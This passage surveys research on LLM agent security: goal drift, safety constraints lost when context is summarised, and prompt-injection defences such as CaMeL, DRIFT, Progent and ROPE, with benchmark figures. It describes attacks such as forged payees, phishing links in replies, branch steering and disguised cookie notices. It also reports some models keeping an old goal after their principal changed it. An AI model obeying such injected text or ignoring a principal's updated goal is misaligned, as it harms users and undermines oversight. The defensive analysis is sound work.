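The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each one the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had lost its goal, with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all versions of the test. People create this situation when they let one agent continue another's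 work or switch models during a long task.

Some of the apparent drift came from an unclear goal. GPT-5 mini didn't fully return to the stated goal until the system prompt specified that the whole budget, including shares the fund already held, had to serve it. After that, it returned to the goal consistently. The added detail made little difference for the other models.

How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy also predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B was better than the Gemini models at following a system prompt when a user message contradicted it, but it was more prone to drift. Training a model to choose correctly between two conflicting messages may therefore do little to stop it from imitating a long record of past actions.

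An agent also has to drop a goal when a principal changes it, so resisting drift isn't always good. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to lower emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet 4.5 usually did too when it used extended reasoning.

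### Rules that disappear from summaries

An agent can also lose part of its goal during a long task because the software deletes it. As the agent's context grows, many harnesses pause the agent, have a language model summarise the context, and continue from the summary alone. This is called compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), harnesses now do it routinely, well before the context is full.

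Summaries tend to keep the objective and lose the constraints. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in long coding tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agent could recover the objective and its progress from its files, but the rules existed only in the context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes another set of tests, in which summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints.

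Compaction can therefore broaden a goal while the agent is working on it. If a user asks an agent to sort out an inbox without paying anyone, the agent may lose the rule against payments some hours later. As in AM-Bench, the agent can still finish its work without the rule, so the user may notice nothing until a payment goes out.

Shortening the context doesn't have to cause this. On a standard set of coding problems, replacing old tool results with placeholders and leaving the rest unchanged worked as well as summarising and cost less. In the tests that produced the 17% figure, copying out the user's constraints in a separate step and keeping them in the context preserved most of them. The copying software has to identify which constraints came from the user, because otherwise it would also preserve a rule planted in an email.

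## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

Most agents decide what to do as they read, so any email or web page they open can influence what they do next. A designer can prevent this by making the agent choose all its actions based on the user's request, before it opens anything an outsider may have written. Instructions injected into that text then can't add an action. This works when the user's request specifies what to do, but not when the user wants the agent to find its tasks in the text.

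### Committing to a list of actions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build agents that resist injection. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits what the agent can do.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls and then carries them out. Asked to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", it plans one call to read today's calendar and another to send an email to John's address, with the body still blank. An injection in a calendar entry can't make the agent delete a file or write to anyone else, but it can change what John receives.

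*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts a fixed plan with ReAct, the usual loop in which the agent chooses each call after reading the last result. In ReAct, an injected instruction can become the agent's next action. With a fixed plan, malicious text can only affect the content handled by the steps already planned, but that can still do harm. For example, if the plan is to find a company report online and email a summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the website can get a phishing message into that email.

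A short list of tools doesn't guarantee safety either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. It needs both to sort tax documents into a folder, but an attacker could inject instructions that make it use the same commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### A planner that never sees the data

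The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as an email address, ordinary software stores it in a named variable. The privileged model can then use the variable's name to request an email without ever seeing the address, because the software fills it in when it calls the email tool.

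CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends this pattern by writing the plan as a program and checking the values that pass through it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the agent may make, with any conditions and loops.
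2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

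The first three steps prevent injected text from adding an action, but the text can still corrupt a value that a planned action uses. The tags and policies are meant to prevent that.

### Paying the bill

For "Pay the bill in this file", the privileged model might write a program like this:

```
bill   = read_file("bill.txt")
payee  = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", bill)
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the amount due?", bill)
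send_money(recipient=payee, amount=amount)
```

Suppose an attacker adds a note to the bill with an instruction to make a second transfer as a service charge. The note may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only answer the two questions. The program contains one payment, so the agent makes only one. An instruction to forward the user's mailbox also fails, because the program has no step for it. However, the quarantined model might add the false charge to the amount due.

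If the attacker has replaced the account number, the quarantined model returns the attacker's number, and the program pays it exactly as planned. Only the policy can stop this. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules covers the case:

send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

A value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source. Both values here come from the file, so the rule blocks the theft. It would also block paying the genuine bill, because the tags record only where a value came from, not whether it is correct.

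A designer who wants the agent to pay bills has to get the account number from somewhere other than the file. The program could look up the payee in the user's contact book, as Seip and colleagues' agent does, or the user could confirm the payment. Either way, the user or a source the user trusts determines the account number, which the original request had left the agent to take from the file.

The result also depends on what the policy checks. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address is still labeled untrusted when it reaches the check. But the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted, so the message is sent. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), writing such policies takes domain expertise, and no method derives them automatically.

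CaMeL applies its policies as the program runs, so it may detect that a payment breaks a rule only after making several other calls. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It can detect that a value from the file will reach send_money, reject the plan, and describe the faulty path to the privileged model, which can then write a better plan.

An attacker can also exploit conditions in the program. If the program pays overdue bills at once and schedules the rest, a false due date can change when a bill is paid. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents, describes the same limit: untrusted data can select a branch already in the plan but can't create one.

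### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

CaMeL's designers argued that its structure makes it secure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a definition that makes it possible to prove or refute such arguments, and applies it to 25 small example agents. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified all the proofs.

The traditional standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. This standard is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability violates it, because an attacker could request a meeting too.

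Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that is identical except that its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. Both agents have the same plan and the same monitor, which is software that allows or denies each tool call and each reading of outside text.

A leak involves two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, with different private data, σ₁ and σ₂. The runs leak this pair if the attacker supplies the same text in both but sees different results:

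Sec(*r*₁) = σ₁, Sec(*r*₂) = σ₂, Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂), Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂)

Here Sec is the private data the run reads, Act is the text the attacker supplies, and Obs is what the attacker observes. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting with the same memory, can leak every pair that the real agent leaks. The attacker may need to send the reference agent a different text to get the same leak.

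In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. If the agent obeys, the attacker learns the number. The reference agent would reveal nothing, because the plan doesn't include fetching anything, so an agent that obeys is not relatively secure.

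In another, Alice has authorised the agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an order to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the agent sends it. This is not a leak under the definition, because an ordinary meeting request would have got the attacker the same calendar. If the email also gets the agent to send a password reset code it holds, the agent fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

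### The fence theorem

A monitor can prevent the leak of Alice's account number by revoking the web-fetching tool when the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a fence. By the fence theorem, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan if, at the first reading of untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing, while the reference agent waits during that step. The real agent then returns to the plan, and the monitor treats the two agents' planned calls identically, so the attacker sees the same thing from both.

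The theorem has several conditions:

- Each injection is a single tool call. An injected program with several steps could overwrite a variable that the plan later sends. To stop such programs, the monitor must fence the sources they could read as well as the tools, and the software must discard any changes they make.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It can't decide when to obey by looking at the private data or at the monitor's replies.
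- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that get through, but not their timing or any refusals. A difference in the number of calls doesn't count as a leak by itself.
- Every call and every reading of untrusted text goes through the monitor, and trusted software runs the plan.
- The run ends. For an agent that works in an endless loop, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever.

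The restrictions on an agent must be in place before the model can act on what it has read. Dongol shows this with plans that include an instruction for the monitor to lock the sending tool.

| Order of steps | What an injected call could send | Relatively secure? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret, and anything already in memory | No |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in memory | No |
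| Lock before reading the email | Nothing | Yes |

An agent that handles one request after another needs its tools restored for each new request. If the monitor restores them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model may obey that email. Restoring them only when a new session starts with an empty context prevents this. But an assistant with long-term memory can bring planted text into the new session, and Dongol models a real attack on ChatGPT that worked this way. The guarantee holds again if the monitor treats stored memories as untrusted text and revokes the tools when the agent loads those memories.

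A fence hinders any task that requires the agent to act on what it has read. To pay the bill, the agent must open the file and then send money. If the monitor revokes the payment tool when the file opens, no injection can use the tool, but the agent can't pay the bill either. This failure doesn't violate the definition, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and can't pay either. A monitor that denies every call would also satisfy the definition, so designers have to measure separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

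### Approving a tool or an exact call

User approval lets an agent use a tool after reading untrusted text. In Dongol's example, the agent repeatedly reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends the reply. The agent's memory also holds private data, but no step in the plan sends it.

If Alice's approval unlocks the sending tool for one use, an injected instruction can use the approval before her reply does. For example, an email tells the agent to send the private data, and the model obeys just after Alice approves her reply. The monitor allows the call because the tool is approved. It then blocks Alice's own reply because the approval has already been used.

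If Alice's approval covers only the exact reply, the monitor denies any injected call with different content, so an injection can at most send the reply she has just approved. Dongol proves that this is relatively secure against every injection that calls the sending tool, provided the attacker can't see timing and the model eventually stops obeying the injection.

An attacker who can see when messages are sent may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply. The attacker can inject an instruction to send the private data, and the monitor allows this only if the data is identical to the approved reply. If it is, the reply goes out one step early. For most private data, this leak reveals very little.

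Having the user approve the exact call works well for this payment. The user sees the amount and the account number, and the agent can make only that payment. In effect, the approval turns a parameter-open request into a fully specified one just before the agent pays. This doesn't help if the file already contained the attacker's account number and the user approves it without checking.

### How a broad plan weakens the guarantee

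Relative security treats whatever the plan normally discloses as permitted. If Alice's plan sends her calendar to anyone who asks, an injection that obtains the calendar does not count as a leak. It would count as a leak if the plan sent the calendar only to her manager. A broader plan can therefore make an agent look more secure without protecting the user any better.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a request that sounds routine but allows broad disclosure. A user asks the assistant to answer an email by looking through recent messages for whatever the sender wants to know. The agent can fix a plan in advance to read the email, search the mailbox and reply. But the sender decides what the agent searches for, and hidden text can make it look up more sensitive material and conceal that in the reply. Under Dongol's definition, this might not count as a leak, because the sender could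 have openly requested the same material.

The definition also doesn't account for how much an attacker learns from a single attempt. For example, a plan might let an outsider guess a secret and learn only whether the guess is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret would still count as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol offers a stricter definition that rules out this case, and agents protected by a fence satisfy it.

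Restricting an agent can make it fail the test when it would otherwise pass. If the plan sends a report to an outsider and an injection reveals the same report through a web request, the agent passes. If the monitor then revokes only the sending tool, the reference agent can no longer disclose the report, so the web request counts as a leak and the agent fails, even though the attacker learns no more than before.

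A narrow plan makes the guarantee more useful. Dongol proves that if an agent is relatively secure, any limit on what the reference agent can disclose also holds for the real agent. A designer can therefore work out what the plan reveals when nobody is attacking it, which is much easier than considering every possible injection.

The plan also controls what the quarantined model can reveal. In one of Dongol's dual-LLM examples, the plan gives that model both Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, then sends its answer to the attacker. Without tags, an injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in its answer. With tags like CaMeL's, the monitor blocks the answer because it draws on private notes, even if no injection has altered it. If the plan instead sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, both numbers pass the check, so a corrupted answer can still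 reveal one fact about the notes. Dongol didn't model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to prevent this.

The theory takes the plan as given and assumes that a trusted planner wrote it. If a vague request leads the planner to share more than the user wanted, the excess still counts as intended. The theory also covers only leaks of private data. An agent that pays an altered bill may send money to the wrong account without disclosing any private data, and it can still count as relatively secure.

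### Requests that leave nothing to plan

A privileged model that receives "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" would have to write its program before knowing whether the inbox holds a bill, an invitation or a complaint. It could plan to read the messages, but the steps after that depend on their contents. Letting the model read them would solve this, but the messages could then influence the plan, which the design is meant to prevent. "Do what Alice asked in her email" has the same problem.

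Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the tasks that an agent can plan without looking. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's tools hold data *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all the data the agent might find:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, over all possible *d*

All other tasks, such as a request to complete the items due today in a to-do app, are data-dependent. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as data-dependent, but only 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its office tasks. Their category is wider than the action-open grade because it includes tasks with simple conditions, such as creating a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. CaMeL can handle such a condition by putting both branches in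 the program.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al.), which shares two authors with CaMeL, acknowledges that dual-LLM designs have no solution when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions, and calls this "a fundamental limitation of maintaining strict separation between planning and data processing". A more capable planner wouldn't remove the limitation, because it would still lack the information it needs. The effect is visible on AgentDyn, where many tasks depend on third-party instructions and CaMeL completes none.

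Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CaMeL, think this matters little for an email assistant, because its choice of actions is very unlikely to need to depend on untrusted data. That holds for their own examples, such as telling regular collaborators about a holiday, where a loop can handle an unknown number of recipients. It doesn't hold for a user who wants the whole inbox dealt with, because a fixed plan can't carry out such an open request. If the agent instead chooses each call as it reads, Dongol's theory doesn't cover it, because without a plan there is no reference agent to compare it with.

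### Planning for many possibilities

A planner can sometimes prepare for what it can't see by writing a branch for each situation it expects. Foerster and colleagues tried this on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where even a simple task may begin with an unexpected window. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.7 branches, while the programs for computer use averaged 39.7. About half the steps in a computer-use plan were fallbacks that a given run never used.

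The tests included 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation. With isolation, it completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt and 56.9% in at least one of five attempts. The paper's claim that agents retain up to 57% of their performance is based on the higher figure, which a user would get only if they could tell which attempt had succeeded.

Foerster and colleagues report that a vague request, one that doesn't describe the starting situation, forces the planner to prepare for exponentially more branches, which raises costs and lowers performance. An attacker can also try to trigger any of these branches. Most of the browsing plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. They expect a plan for a specific task, such as a transfer of funds, to be harder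 to steer because the attacker would have to coordinate several false observations.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, is more flexible because its planner chooses one call at a time, but the software stores untrusted results in variables the planner can't read. The planner can query a quarantined model about a hidden email, but that model's output is limited to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". The email can therefore influence which action the planner chooses, but instructions in the email can't reach the planner.

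With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test, excluding a few cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly. Without attacks, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent without policies. Many of the failures were intentional, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocks payments once the planner has read untrusted text. The test didn't include fixed-list answers, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks FIDES could complete with them.

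For the inbox, a designer could limit the quarantined model's answer for each message to "pay", "reply", "file" or "ignore", and write a short plan for each answer. The user would then delegate a choice among four known actions instead of anything an email might request. An email telling the agent to change a password would have no effect, but a forged invoice could still lead the agent to choose "pay". The payment plan would therefore need its own check on the payee, such as looking them up in the user's contacts or asking the user to approve the exact transfer.

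## Permissions derived from the goal and changed during the task

An agent with a fixed plan can't carry out a task whose steps appear only in the mail. Other defences let the agent choose each step as it goes, and check every tool call against limits based on the user's request. Their designers have to decide what happens when the agent reads something that calls for a step outside those limits. If nobody can loosen the limits, the defence will block legitimate work. If the decision to loosen them depends on what the agent has read, an attacker may be able to influence that decision.

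### Limits set before the agent starts

The simplest of these defences is the tool filter, which comes with the AgentDojo benchmark. Before the agent starts, a language model lists the tools that the user's request requires, and the software removes the rest, with no way to restore them during the task. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested the filter on GPT-4o and found that it cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 6.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed slightly more tasks with the filter than without it (72.2% against 69.1%).

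The filter doesn't restrict how the agent uses the remaining tools, such as whom it pays, and 11.1% of attacks in the banking tasks still succeeded. When a user asks the agent to do what an email says, the filter may also remove tools the task needs, because it has to choose the tools before the agent reads the email.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets more detailed limits. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the task, with a checklist of arguments for each call. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, an injected instruction to book a flight from London to New York uses a permitted tool but fails the checklist.

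DRIFT can also approve departures from the plan and delete suspicious instructions. The researchers added these components one at a time in tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 30.7 |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.2 | 2.1 |
| The same, with a model that can approve departures | 58.5 | 5.4 |
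| The same, with a model that deletes suspicious instructions | 57.3 | 1.4 |

The fixed limits stopped most attacks, but they also made the agent fail almost a third of the tasks it had been completing. Most of these failures were on longer tasks. Fixed and adjustable limits worked about equally well for tasks of one or two calls, but success under fixed limits fell sharply for tasks of three or more.

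A planner that can't look anything up may also invent details. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user wants the agent to send Lily a summary of a document she linked to in an email. DRIFT's planner didn't have Lily's address, so it put a made-up one in the checklist. When the agent tried to reply to her real address, the software blocked the email because the address didn't match the checklist. The agent then sent the summary to the made-up address.

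### Letting a model judge each step

When the agent departs from DRIFT's plan, a model called the validator classifies the tool being called as read-only, as changing data, or as acting on other people or systems, such as by sending an email. The software allows any read-only tool. For the others, the validator judges whether the call fits the user's original intent. If so, the software adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, the agent must ask the user, which the researchers' tests always counted as a refusal.

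The validator recovered about three quarters of the task completion lost under the fixed plan, but attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.4% because permissions could be revised after the agent had started reading. The component that deletes suspicious instructions brought attack success back down, but it is also a model that an attacker can try to fool.

Intent is a poor guide when the user has delegated the choice of action. If the user wants the agent to follow an email's instructions, almost anything in the email could fit that intent. In practice, DRIFT can be too strict. In one task, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in John's email about updating a code repository. DRIFT stopped the agent from copying the repository because that step wasn't in the original plan.

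Task Shield, the defence that Jia and colleagues propose, judges every step. A language model extracts the instructions from each message, including the agent's own plans and the text that tools return. Instructions from the user become a list of goals, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. The model then scores how much any other instruction or tool call *e* contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, and the software adds up the scores:

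*C*(*e*) = *c*(*e*, *t*₁) + … + *c*(*e*, *t*ₙ)

If the total is zero, the software blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals. This standard is lenient. For example, if the user asks the agent to share a budget but doesn't say where the file is, a search through recent files would get a middling score and pass.

Only the user can add a goal to the list of goals, but outside text can determine what a goal involves. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", and the to-do list contains paying an electricity bill and buying groceries. Both items serve the user's goal, so the agent can do them. An item that an attacker added to the to-do list would seem to serve that goal equally well. The model's input shows which tool returned the item but not who wrote it.

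With Task Shield, the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo fell to 2.1%, and the agent completed 73.2% of tasks when it was not under attack. The researchers tested only fixed attacks and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defence might fool the models that extract and score instructions.

### Asking before permissions grow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) treats adding permissions differently from removing them. Its policies are rules about tools and their arguments, such as one that allows Slack messages only to a particular person. Ordinary software checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent works.

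Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The software applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if it allows nothing new:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A logic solver checks this condition, so persuasive text in an email can't affect the result. Any other change needs approval.

For example, a user makes an action-open request by asking the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This change needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name, which needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows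 it and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver flags the change for approval.

Progent can therefore handle a task that a fixed plan can't, provided that whoever approves the changes can tell Alice's wishes from an attacker's. The operator can give that decision to a person or set the software to approve or deny every expansion automatically. An organisation can also forbid certain calls, and no later policy can override that.

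In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the protection came from the models that write the policies. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. It was 2.5% when the first policy was kept unchanged throughout, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

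Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, which suggests that users would get few approval requests. But AgentDojo has few tasks like the one with Alice's email, and an agent working through an inbox might need new permissions far more often. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may relax its constraints when tool results contain adversarial text. Approval prevents this only if the user reads the requests carefully.

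### Restricting where values come from

ROPE lets the agent choose its tools and their order but restricts where it can get sensitive values. Before anyone uses the agent, its designers list every tool that can change something and the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each of these arguments has a default rule about which sources are acceptable.

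For each new task, a language model called the router adjusts these rules. It reads the user's request, the user's account details and the list of rules, but nothing that an outsider could have written. Most of the rules draw on three kinds of trusted text:

- the request itself and the user's own identity;
- messages from a source that the request names, if the platform has authenticated the sender;
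- the user's own protected records, such as a bank's log of past payments.

When the agent calls a tool, ordinary software checks that each guarded value appears in full in text from an accepted source. The rules stay the same during the task, but the accepted text grows as the agent reads more from those sources. New information can therefore make an action possible without a model having to classify that information as trustworthy.

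This partly solves the problem of "do what Alice asked in her email". The request names Alice, so the agent can use an address from an email she really sent but not from a forgery, because the platform records the actual sender. "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" names nobody, so a new supplier's account number would have no accepted source, though the agent might still be able to pay a supplier in the user's payment records.

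Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches an argument guarded in this way. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that attackers can't alter the protected records, and that the list of tools and arguments is complete. It doesn't show that the agent uses a value properly, so an attacker might still, for example, persuade the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice.

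The proof also doesn't cover arguments that the rules don't restrict, such as the body of a message. In one test, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article. An injection in the article got the agent to send her a phishing link as well, and ROPE allowed it because the user had named Alice as the recipient.

### Helpful instructions from strangers

Most of these results come from AgentDojo, where an agent rarely has to change its plan. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require dynamic planning, in which the agent must work out new steps after it starts reading. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. It can also do well by ignoring every instruction in outside text, because few of those instructions help with the user's task.

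AgentDyn, a hand-written benchmark released in February 2026, tests defences without these shortcuts. It has 60 open-ended tasks, with 20 each for shopping, GitHub and daily life. Combining them with 28 attacker tasks gives 560 attack cases. An average task takes 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps, 1.4 applications and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

Every AgentDyn task requires dynamic planning and has at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must follow to finish. For example, the agent may have to follow a shop's instruction to verify the account with a one-time password the shop has just emailed, or GitHub's instruction to download the latest changes first because of a conflict. The user didn't mention these steps, and the agent learns of them from the same kind of text that an attacker could use. AgentDyn places the attackers'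 instructions where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as in a web page's advertising banner.

A task can need dynamic planning even when the request is narrow. For example, a user can specify exactly what to buy, and the agent may still have to find out that the shop requires a password. Ma and colleagues classify 22 of the 60 tasks as fully specified, 30 as parameter-open and only 8 as action-open (they counted 12 in their earlier AutoDojo study).

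### What the defences cost on AgentDyn

The table gives results for three commercial models. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 / 37.8 | 51.7 / 20.6 | 60.0 / 11.9 |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3 / 31.2 | 51.7 / 23.9 | 56.7 / 11.3 |
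| Marking outside text | 55.0 / 27.6 | 58.3 / 16.9 | 58.3 / 3.8 |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60.0 / 27.2 | 58.3 / 14.5 | 56.7 / 8.2 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0 / 1.7 | 11.7 / 1.8 | 11.7 / 1.3 |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0 / 0.9 | 1.7 / 0.7 | 1.7 / 0.0 |
| Tool filter | 8.3 / 4.2 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 / 1.7 | 25.0 / 1.6 | 13.3 / 0.0 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 3.1 |
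| CaMeL | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it fixes its program before the agent can learn about steps such as the password check. The tool filter removed tools that the agent needed later. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble identifying which of the many tools a task needed, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did best among the defences that restrict actions, but it lost 29% to 44% of the tasks that the undefended agents completed.

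PIGuard and ProtectAI couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard2 discards a tool's whole output when it detects an injection, so it is more harmful than it looks in the table. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 20.8% of its tasks with PromptGuard2 and 55.5% with no defence.

The researchers also tested Meta SecAlign, the version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, and consider it one of the more practical options. It completed 55.0% of tasks, with an attack success rate of 9.0%. The original Llama completed 10.0% of tasks, with an attack success rate of 11.9%, so the training seems to have improved tool use much more than resistance to attack.

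GPT-4o gets 33% with no defence and 30% with DRIFT on Weng and colleagues' combined score for security and utility. The other two models also score higher with no defence than with DRIFT. But the score gives similar weight to attacks and unfinished tasks. Someone would probably accept many unfinished tasks to prevent one successful attack if their agent can move money, but perhaps not if it only drafts replies.

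Open-endedness may not explain all of the lost work. With Progent, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed none of the 20 shopping tasks, and DRIFT did worst on shopping with all three models. But Ma and colleagues classify 16 of those 20 tasks as fully specified. The shopping tasks are also the longest, averaging 9.3 steps, and have the most tools. Undefended agents also struggle with long tasks. Under attack, GPT-4o completed all of the two-step tasks but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps.

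### Older models and a fixed attack

The main results come from older models and one attack, AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. The researchers chose older models partly because newer ones have probably seen this attack in training. They also told the agents to complete every task "without requesting user confirmation", because otherwise the agents often stopped to ask. DRIFT and Progent are meant to consult the user about unexpected steps, and the tests leave this out. A user who answered could probably have helped the agents finish some of the tasks they left incomplete, but might also have approved some attacks. The study also cites an earlier version of Progent, so its results may not apply to the current one.

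An appendix repeats the tests with newer models, using the same attack.

| Defence | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 / 0.4 | 61.7 / 5.0 | 71.7 / 0.9 |
| Progent | 23.3 / 0.0 | 15.0 / 1.2 | 16.7 / 0.2 |
| DRIFT | 10.0 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 28.3 / 0.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The restrictions reduced task completion just as much for these models, though few attacks against them succeeded even without the restrictions. DRIFT lowered attack success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 by less than one percentage point and task completion by 43 points. DRIFT also did far worse with GPT-5.1 than with GPT-4o, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily work better within these limits.

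The defences might be more worthwhile against stronger attacks. When the researchers designed attacks for particular scenarios, success rates rose only to between 2.1% and 5.6%. However, the near-target injections in *On Task, Off Track* produced wrong results on AgentDyn far more often, even with newer models. Limiting the agent's tools would not by itself prevent many of them.

### Later defences on the same tasks

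Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn in August 2026. GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% with no defense, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. ROPE cut attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%, and the rate with ROPE was between 0.2% and 0.3% across four models. Two of ROPE's designers also worked on both DRIFT and AgentDyn, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful. AgentDyn also identifies senders more reliably than real platforms do.

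To measure what the router adds, the researchers replaced it with fixed rules that applied to every request.

| Where sensitive values may come from | Tasks completed without attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| The default sources for each argument | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Sources the router chooses for each request | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Anything the agent can find | 35.0 | 30.6 |

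When a router adjusted the rules to each request, the agent completed as many tasks as it did under the loosest rules and was nearly as secure as under the strictest. The router can do this safely because it chooses the rules before the agent reads anything untrusted.

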